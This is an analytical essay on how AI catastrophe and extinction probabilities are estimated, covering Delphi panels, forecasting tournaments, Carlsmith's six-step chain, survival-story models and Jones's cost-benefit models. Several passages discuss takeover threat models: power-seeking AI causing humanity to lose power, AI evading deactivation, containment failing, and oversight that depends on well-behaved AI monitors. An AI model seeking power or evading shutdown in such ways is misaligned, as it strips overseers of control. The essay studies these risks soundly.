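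The financial threshold is therefore much easier to reach. Spread over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, or roughly 0.02% of world output. According to written comments in the study, losses from AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks had already passed "$20b per year", apparently the $100 billion divided by five. The scale doesn't specify whether a catastrophe has to be a single disaster or can be five years of accumulated losses. Anyone who counted accumulated losses and believed those figures should have put the chance of catastrophe near 100%.

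Another panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. A third asked whether "harm" meant all harm involving AI or only the harm beyond what would occur in a world without AI. SaferAI's cyber models include that comparison explicitly, but in this study each panellist had to decide which meaning to use.

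Saeri and colleagues found part of the problem in their pilot. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, but some risks were already causing more damage than that every year, so they raised it to $100 billion. They left the level below unchanged, and a loss of $50 billion now fits neither level. They also acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent across different kinds of harm.

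This could produce high figures even if no panellist expects mass death. Suppose a panellist sees a 1% chance that AI kills over a million people by 2030 and a 20% chance that it causes $100 billion of losses. On this scale, the panellist should answer at least 20%. A reader who sees "catastrophic" explained as "more than 1 million deaths or…" could easily take that 20% as mostly a forecast of deaths, and the published averages don't separate deaths from losses.

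The paper compares its results with those of forecasting tournaments, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The panel's top figure is about 60 to 2,000 times as high. Both sets of figures could be right, because the tournaments asked about at least 800 million deaths, while the panel's threshold was 1 million deaths and could be met by financial losses instead.

Saeri and colleagues also describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". The Metaculus question they cite sets its threshold at 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, which is much lower than theirs for deaths and higher for money. Agreement within an order of magnitude is also a very weak check, because an estimate of 10% would be consistent with anything from 1% to 100%.

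### Eighteen risks at 10% each

It is tempting to combine the 18 risks into one number. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

At the other extreme, the risks could be so closely connected that the less likely ones happen only when the most likely one does. The chance of at least one catastrophe then equals the chance of the most likely risk, which is 10% in this example and 21.5% with the panel's actual averages.

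A shared cause can bring the chance of at least one catastrophe close to this lower limit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI development goes badly wrong. If it does, each of the 18 catastrophes has an independent 50% chance, and if it doesn't, none happens. Each risk has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is only 20%.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one, because catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, although according to the supplement they were designed to be mutually exclusive. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

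Some of the 24 risks are causes of others. One panellist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads directly to other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low probability because other categories already covered its consequences. Both approaches are reasonable, but adding up the answers would count some catastrophes several times and others once.

In MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers repeat the warning against combining the figures. Neil Thompson, director of the MIT group, calls it "incredibly worrisome" to see 10% across so many areas. But if the areas overlap this much, their number adds less cause for worry than it seems to. The researchers could also have asked the panel for the chance of at least one such catastrophe by 2030.

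### Accuracy and agreement

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed Delphi in the 1950s to get the benefits of group discussion without letting senior or forceful people dominate it. In 1968 RAND ran a large set of experiments using questions with known answers. Anonymous feedback improved the group's estimate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made it worse. *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989) reports that, in four sales-forecasting tasks, Delphi produced more accurate forecasts than an average of the individuals' original ones, as did the three other group methods in the study.

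Delphi rounds improve accuracy when the experts who are most wrong change their estimates the most. Suppose three experts estimate a probability at 2%, 4% and 30%, and the true figure is 3%. Their average is 12%. If the third expert reads the others' reasons and drops to 12%, the average falls to 6%, much closer to the truth. But if all three simply move halfway towards the average, their new estimates are 7%, 8% and 21%. The gap between the highest and lowest has halved, but the average is still 12%, so the group's estimate is no more accurate.

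An organiser who sees only the estimates can't tell whether such convergence comes from learning or conformity. According to OTexts, the rounds usually stop when the variation in answers has fallen to a satisfactory level, which is a test of agreement. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and found that some pressure towards consensus remains even in Delphi. They also warn that panellists may treat a colleague's confidence as a mark of status, when it may have little to do with expertise.

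In *Delphi*, Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991) concluded that the method slightly reduces the errors that groups introduce, but that the usual feedback cancels this benefit because it is too poor for panellists to learn from each other. Saeri and colleagues provided better feedback than many, because their panellists could read each other's reasons.

Harsher critics doubted that expertise made much difference. *Delphi Critique* cites considerable evidence that lay people and experts usually give indistinguishable results, and calls the agreement among panelists "manipulated group suggestion". The dispute has been hard to settle because researchers have seldom checked Delphi forecasts against outcomes. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* notes that the few validation studies often don't report the conditions they were run under, so it is hard to tell which features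 of Delphi improve accuracy.

### Testing the experts first

A standard Delphi study gives every panellist the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at TU Delft, developed a method that tests the experts and weights them by their results. Each expert first answers calibration questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows or will soon learn the answers. For each question, the expert gives a value with a 5% chance of being too high, a median estimate, and a value with a 5% chance of being too low.

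With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. Suppose the actual counts are five, five, five and five. Half of the answers are outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them, so this expert is badly overconfident. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which here is about 1 in 7,000. The weight is then:

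weight = calibration score × information score

The information score rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't score well by giving a very wide range for every question. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, although the analyst still records their answers.

Volcanologists used the method on the Caribbean island of Montserrat during the eruptions that began in 1995. The statistician Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that its good record came partly from testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke replied in 2017 with an analysis of 33 studies, using some questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. The weighted combination still usually did better than an equally weighted average.

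Saeri and colleagues asked no calibration questions. They chose specialists instead of proven forecasters because the questions required technical knowledge, and they concede that the resulting probabilities may be less well calibrated. They could still have checked calibration with questions whose answers would be known before the paper came out. In September 2025, for example, they could have asked for a range for the best score by the following spring on Cybench, the hacking test used in SaferAI's models.

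Such questions would have exposed some of the overconfidence but revealed less about forecasts of catastrophe, because skill at predicting next spring's test scores may not carry over to predicting a million deaths.

### Beliefs, rankings and tolerable risk

Saeri and colleagues defend their figures in a footnote as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They use the 10% line only as a reference point for comparing the 24 risks, and note that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. On this view, the study is meant to help governments and companies decide which risks to deal with first.

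A ranking can be useful even when the probabilities behind it are inaccurate, as long as the differences between risks are larger than the noise. The average severity scores of the top five risks range only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each risk also had a different set of raters, so a difference between two scores may come from the raters rather than the risks.

The severity average also has a fault similar to those of risk matrices, because it treats the five levels as equally spaced when each is far worse than the one before. A risk certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3, as does one with equal chances of "negligible" and "catastrophic" harm. If the harm is physical, the first would hurt or kill at most 99 people, while the second would kill at least 500,000 on average. The probability of catastrophe is a better guide for anyone worried about disasters.

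One question avoided the problem of different raters by showing all the panellists all 24 risks and asking them to choose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%. Both also rank near the top for severity, so their high severity rankings are probably not due to who rated them. The order of the other risks is less reliable. For instance, overreliance on AI came eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity.

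The researchers sometimes go beyond the modest interpretation. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public web page, states that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. Both the page and the paper argue that such a probability would be intolerable under established rules for managing risk, and the paper cites guidelines for dams. That argument works only if 10% is a reasonable estimate of the real risk and "catastrophe" means something like what dam engineers mean by it. The study supports neither assumption, because it ranks beliefs and uses a threshold for catastrophe that scams might already have passed. Stronger safeguards may well be justified, but the comparison with dams adds little to the case for them.

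Readers also can't tell from an average rating how many experts allowed for attackers adapting, though one panellist who rated toxic content did so explicitly. SaferAI's models leave out any response by defenders, but a critic can at least see that omission.

The figures also go out of date quickly. One panellist based an estimate on trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Three months after the final round, the UK's AI Security Institute concluded that, for hacking tasks, this length was growing much faster than it had thought. A new round could take account of this, and Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the survey as AI improves.

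### RAND's panel on laws and policies

Researchers can also use Delphi to judge policies. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts to rate how desirable and feasible 11 categories of measures were that might make an AI catastrophe less likely. The panel completed three rounds in January and February 2025.

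The experts were not very hopeful about most of the measures, and by the end of the study they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. They thought incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, were the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors worst.

Saeri and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that voluntary action by developers is not enough. Their panel put most of the responsibility on governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. The two results are compatible, since a law can be necessary and still have little chance of passing. The RAND panel thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, which must have counted against any measure that depended on it.

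Questions about desirability have no answers that can be checked later, so it is especially hard to tell whether a panel that converges on them has learned anything. Feasibility is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a legislature has passed a law. Romanosky and colleagues suggested that progress might come from the states and from voluntary measures. By the time they published in March 2026, over a year after the panel had finished, California had already passed its law on frontier AI.

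## Forecasts of human extinction from AI

The MIT panel's question about catastrophe combined mass deaths with financial losses. Other researchers have asked about extinction, or about humanity permanently losing control of its future. Some collect probabilities from a group of forecasters, who then debate the answers. Others break the path to disaster into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Their estimates range from about one in a thousand to well over one in five, partly because their methods differ.

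### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known forecasting contest on this subject ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about half were experts on dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. Three months earlier, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Karger and Tetlock then helped run the 2022 contest, which was designed to work around this problem.

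Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate groups, and later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate.

Forecasters who correctly predict extinction can't be rewarded afterwards. For distant questions, the organisers therefore rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, which is known as reciprocal scoring. They also paid for written arguments that persuaded others. The hope behind reciprocal scoring is that the easiest way to guess a careful stranger's answer is to work out the right answer yourself. This fails if there is an easier clue, and the background material on AI provided one by listing seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

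The AI question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | Close to 0 | 0.25% |
| Median | 0.38% | 3% |
| Upper quartile | 1% | 12% |

The median expert's estimate is about eight times the median superforecaster's. The experts also disagree widely with each other. A quarter of them gave at least 12%, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

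Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid participants for being persuasive. Some participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One doubted that written comment threads suited such a complex subject, and another described teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

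People who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This is only weak evidence for the lower figures, because the superforecasters did well on this measure mainly by predicting each other's answers, and they are a small community whose members often compare forecasts. The experts were not a neutral sample either, since about 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

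The wording of such questions can also change the answers enormously. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples. Wording probably affects practised forecasters less, but the tournament didn't test this.

### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people picked from the two ends of the debate. The 11 "sceptics", mostly superforecasters, began with a median forecast of 0.10% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 "concerned" participants, all experts, began with a median of 25%. Because of how the participants were picked, this 250-fold difference doesn't measure how much experts disagree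 in general.

After eight weeks, the median estimate was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned participants. Lack of effort doesn't explain the gap, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

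The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could operate on its own and avoid deactivation. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This figure is an average over both possible answers, so a surprising result could narrow the gap further. Still, nothing the group expected to learn by 2030 would remove most of the disagreement.

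Much of the disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median forecast was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. So they disagreed much more about how soon and how completely things might go wrong than about whether AI was dangerous. Some sceptics considered even a 1% risk high.

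### How the near-term AI forecasts fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by late 2025. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three others about tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

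The experts' better forecasts on the four questions don't show that they are also right about extinction. Multiplying their advantage on each question makes the results about 65 times as likely on their forecasts as on the superforecasters', but that calculation treats the questions as independent, and the same general progress in AI drove all four. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, where both groups were too optimistic. The experts may have leaned towards rapid change in every field and happened to be right about AI.

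Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, though the group medians did somewhat better. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views of long-term risk, so these results give little reason yet to prefer either group's extinction estimate. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

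Forecasters who were wrong about the speed of AI progress should still change some of their estimates. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and among AI experts it rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' original figure is therefore probably out of date by their own reasoning, but the experts' estimate would still be six times as high if both groups agreed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

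### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
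| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

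The product is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give a low answer whatever the subject, because people seldom call a step nearly certain. Someone who never assigns a step more than 90% can't get a result above about 53% from six steps, or about 12% from twenty, even if the disaster is practically inevitable.

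Forecasters may also struggle to imagine fully that the earlier steps have happened. To estimate the fifth step, they have to picture a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power. If people couldn't prevent that, they may be worse at controlling AI than they seem today, which should raise the probability, but governments would presumably react strongly to such a disaster, which should lower it. A forecaster who estimates the probability from today's perspective misses both effects.

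The chain also describes only one route to catastrophe. Someone could deliberately use AI to destroy humanity without the third step happening, so 5% is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

Small changes to the steps compound, as they do in SaferAI's cyberattack models. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises Carlsmith's result from 5% to 12%. He later raised his estimate above 10%. A low product isn't necessarily reassuring. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes a blogger who combined probabilities to get 2.6% and still thought the world should be doing a lot more to prevent a catastrophe.

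The best argument for the method is that it makes the source of a disagreement easier to find. A reader who thinks 5% is far too low can point to the step they think is wrong, which they can't do when a superforecaster gives only the final number.

### The mean and the typical result

A single figure for each step also hides how unsure people are about it. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry for an essay contest on AI by the health economist Bates, includes that uncertainty in the calculation. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for probabilities of six steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds AGI and setting no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave a probability of 18.7% for all six steps happening.

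Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The geometric mean of all 5,000 results was 1.6%.

A simpler case shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%. You think both values are equally likely, and learning one wouldn't tell you anything about the other. There are four equally likely combinations, with these probabilities of disaster:

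- 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%
- 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%
- 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%
- 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

The median and the geometric mean are both 9%, but the ordinary mean is 25%. The result is high only when both steps are high.

Bates called 1.6% the best estimate of the risk. But if you hold the beliefs in the example, you should expect disaster 25% of the time, because that is how often it happens across the four combinations. For independent steps, the mean of the products always equals the product of the means:

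E(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = E(p₁) × E(p₂) × … × E(pₙ)

The simulation therefore couldn't have reduced the 18.7%, apart from sampling error. Bates acknowledges that the simple mean stays far above the geometric one and that people could dispute which gives fair betting odds. The choice changes the estimate about twelvefold. Rasmussen's team had a similar problem when they took a geometric mean for the reactor's control rods.

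The spread of results is more useful than the 1.6% figure. It suggests that, if these people's views are roughly right, most of the danger lies in a minority of possible worlds where nearly every step is likely. Bates concludes that finding out which kind of world we are in would be very valuable. The most informative question was whether people could contain an AI system trying to take power, and the self-described experts differed most from the others on this question.

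SaferAI drew all the values in a sample from one expert, but Bates's simulation could combine one person's high estimate for one step with another person's low estimate for the next. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated. In the two-step example, if both probabilities are always high or low together, the mean overall probability rises from 25% to 41%.

### When every safeguard must fail

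Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity could survive. They describe four:

- AI never becomes extremely powerful, because the science is too hard.
- Humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any system that does have destructive goals.

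Humanity is doomed only if all four safeguards fail, so the probability of doom is the product of their chances of failure, each assuming that the earlier safeguards have failed. If each chance of failure is 50%, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It is 66% if each chance is 90%, and 0.01% if each is 10%.

The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, but sceptics bear more of the burden of argument. Carlsmith's sceptics only need to cast doubt on one step in a chain towards disaster, whereas Cappelen and colleagues want sceptics to explain which safeguard will work and why. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes this approach as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for outcomes in which something saves it.

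The framing also affects the estimate. Someone who has no idea about any of Carlsmith's six steps and gives each a 50% probability gets 1.6%. The same person gets 6.25% from the four safeguards, only because there are fewer probabilities to multiply.

The estimated risk will be too low if a chain leaves out some routes to disaster, and too high if a list leaves out some ways to survive. Dung's *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* makes the second point with scenarios in which many powerful AI systems exist at once. Some of these scenarios don't fit any of the four survival stories.

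Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examined how the safeguards depend on each other. If AI becomes extremely powerful, people will probably need other AI systems to watch it. That works only if the watching systems have acceptable goals, so when the third safeguard fails, much of the fourth fails too. Grossi supposed that half of all oversight methods need well-behaved AI in this way. The fourth safeguard's chance of working then falls from 50% to 25%, and the probability of doom becomes:

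0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 9.4%

That is half as high again as before. Grossi then added a third group of methods, which depend on a ban, and got 10.4%.

The original formula can already handle this, because one of its terms is the probability that oversight fails given that the other safeguards have failed. Grossi's criticism applies less to the formula than to people who enter 50% for that term without thinking about what the condition means. But the corrected figures are hardly more secure, because they come from treating two or three groups of methods as equally likely to supply the solution, and a different grouping would give different figures.

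Grossi also allows for ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding one safeguard with a 50% chance of working halves the original 6.25% to about 3.1%, and adding four such safeguards reduces it to 0.4%. Someone who claims complete ignorance can therefore get anything from 0.4% to 10.4%, depending on how they divide up what they don't know.

Trying to use one safeguard may also damage another. Suppose an accident frightens governments into trying to ban advanced AI. Research funding disappears, but somebody builds a powerful system anyway, and by then the methods for controlling it are out of date. Considering four safeguards once each, in sequence, leaves out this kind of reaction, just as SaferAI's models leave out defenders who respond to attackers.

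These figures are also not comparable with the tournament's, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years instead of the period to 2100 and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as doom. A danger with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening within a thousand years. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues point out that over such a long period even nation states pose serious risks of extinction-level catastrophe.

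### The case against using these numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on any of these estimates. They accept forecasting as an academic activity, but they say that a state that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people reasons they could accept. A forecaster's number is such a reason only if something supports it. They consider three kinds of support and reject each.

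An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Human extinction from AI has no such set of past cases, or reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is a matter of degree, since no two events are exactly alike. Tetlock has argued that even apparently unique political events belong to broader classes. A country leaving the euro, for instance, is also a case of failed negotiations and of withdrawal from a treaty. For AI, the problem is choosing between classes that give opposite answers. The long history of slow change cited by the sceptics suggests a very low risk, while the mammal extinctions cited by the concerned group suggest a very high one. Both classes have some value as evidence, but the records don't establish how much weight to give each.

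A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have seen thousands of small ones and can work out from physics how the frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Carlsmith's steps and the four safeguards structure the argument, and evidence can bear on some parts of it, such as how quickly AI improves. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers for the later steps remain personal judgments, however precisely Carlsmith states them.

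Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record is little help in judging their forecasts of small risks, because scoring rules barely lower the scores of people who exaggerate those risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better under a common logarithmic scoring rule.

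This figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets hides the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough, and if all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Detecting gross exaggeration takes even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated disasters, and 1% is right every time, the chance that none of them happens is about 0.7%. So inflated estimates of rare events can be detected in principle. The more serious obstacle is that nobody has 500 questions similar enough to AI extinction for the test to mean much.

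Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high answers. Under the logarithmic rule, anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, and they infer that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. In a footnote, they give the more exact result that the best report is the mean. If you think the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10, the mean is about 5%. That is about half the high figure and 500 times the low one, but it is your probability and not an exaggeration, for the same reason that 25% was the right answer in the two-step example.

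Narayanan and Kapoor's other reasons for suspecting that the forecasts are too high are stronger. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to join forecasting communities that discuss it. With little evidence to correct them, these initial leanings may persist. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside most reasons for suspecting that the forecasts are too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict others.

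### The number inside a decision

The standard reply is that when a government refuses to state a probability, its decisions still imply one, and nobody can challenge that figure if officials don't write it down. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would do $100 trillion of damage. A government that weighs costs against expected benefits and rejects the rule is acting as though the chance of disaster is less than 1 in 5,000.

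Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments need not decide in this way. A criminal court acquits a defendant who is probably guilty if the proof falls short, and people don't consider this a mistake about probability. But courts demand so much proof because most people think it is worse to punish the innocent than to free the guilty. Anyone who wants a similar standard for AI has to argue either that needless restrictions would be worse than a preventable catastrophe, or that the catastrophe is very unlikely, which is itself a claim about probability.

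Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. One reader replied that the risk could also be high, so governments should check that the policies would be good enough in that case too. The same reader noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor confidently call restrictions on AI development "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), which is also a judgment about the probability of extinction, though it doesn't include a figure.

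A forecaster can avoid overstating the support for a number by giving a range, or by giving separate figures for what the evidence supports and what it merely leaves possible. Readers may still interpret the same figure very differently. Lina Khan, for example, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

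Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers raised a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on the probability of extinction. A forecast of extinction normally includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger. If engineers were sure to deflect a large asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection mission. Some of the concerned forecasters lowered their estimates because governments had started to take AI risk seriously. If a government relaxed its efforts because of those lower estimates, it would remove one of the reasons for them. To choose a policy, a government needs at least an estimate of the risk if it acts and another if it doesn't.

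## Expected value and the price of avoiding catastrophe

A government that has estimated the risk with and without a policy still has to decide whether the policy is worth its cost. Economists usually recommend the option with the highest expected value.

In this calculation, any uncertainty about the probability carries over in full to the expected deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the median starting forecast of the chance of extinction was 0.1% in the sceptical group and 25% in the concerned group. With 8 billion lives at stake, those forecasts imply 8 million and 2 billion expected deaths, which differ by the same factor of 250 as the forecasts.

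The best decision may still be the same for sceptics and concerned forecasters. If a precaution is worth its cost at any risk above 0.01%, both groups should want it when their estimates exceed that threshold. They should disagree only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of it. An expected-value model can show where the threshold is and which assumptions move it.

### Trading growth against extinction

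Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford. In his simplest model, the AI raises consumption by *g* = 10% a year, and each year of use carries a probability δ of extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. A typical American figure is $10 million for the remaining 40 years of a 40-year-old's life, or $250,000 a year. That is about six times average consumption, so *v* is about 6. If δ is 1%, a year of use costs 6% of a year's consumption and gains 10%, so people should start. If δ is 2%, the cost is 12%, so they should never start. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up".

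As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to their consumption, and eventually they should stop. When they should stop depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With δ at 1%, the results are:

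| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The large drop between the first two rows occurs because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With γ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, Jones's utility function is:

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Life today has a utility of 6, death has a utility of 0, and life with infinite consumption has a utility of 7. Someone maximizing expected utility would therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death, even in exchange for infinite consumption.

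In Jones's second model, people face the risk once, when they adopt the AI, and the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. That growth would eventually deliver half of the gain from infinite wealth (after discounting), so the highest acceptable risk falls from one in seven to one in 14, or 7.1%. The table shows the highest acceptable risk for three kinds of benefit.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
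|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the last column, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In this model, extra consumption is worth less the more people already have, but extra years of life don't lose value in this way. When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives therefore justify far more risk than any increase in wealth would.

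With γ at 2 and growth as the only benefit, the threshold of 4.9% lies between the two groups' forecasts, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should go ahead and someone who puts it at 25% should not. But if AI would also halve the death rate, the threshold of 29% is above both forecasts, so both should go ahead. Their 250-fold disagreement would then matter less than whether AI can double the human lifespan, which extinction forecasters have seldom debated.

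Jones points out that the models omit the option of delaying to make the AI safer first, which may be better. The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think extinction would be worse.

### A budget for safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks what society should pay to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. He then counts only people already alive and values each life at the usual $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000).

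In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He finds that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. When he changes one input at a time, the best budget stays above 5% of GDP. Across 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, it averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the runs, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

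These budgets look too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The equation in this March 2025 draft appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which overstates the benefit of safety spending relative to its cost by a factor of ten.

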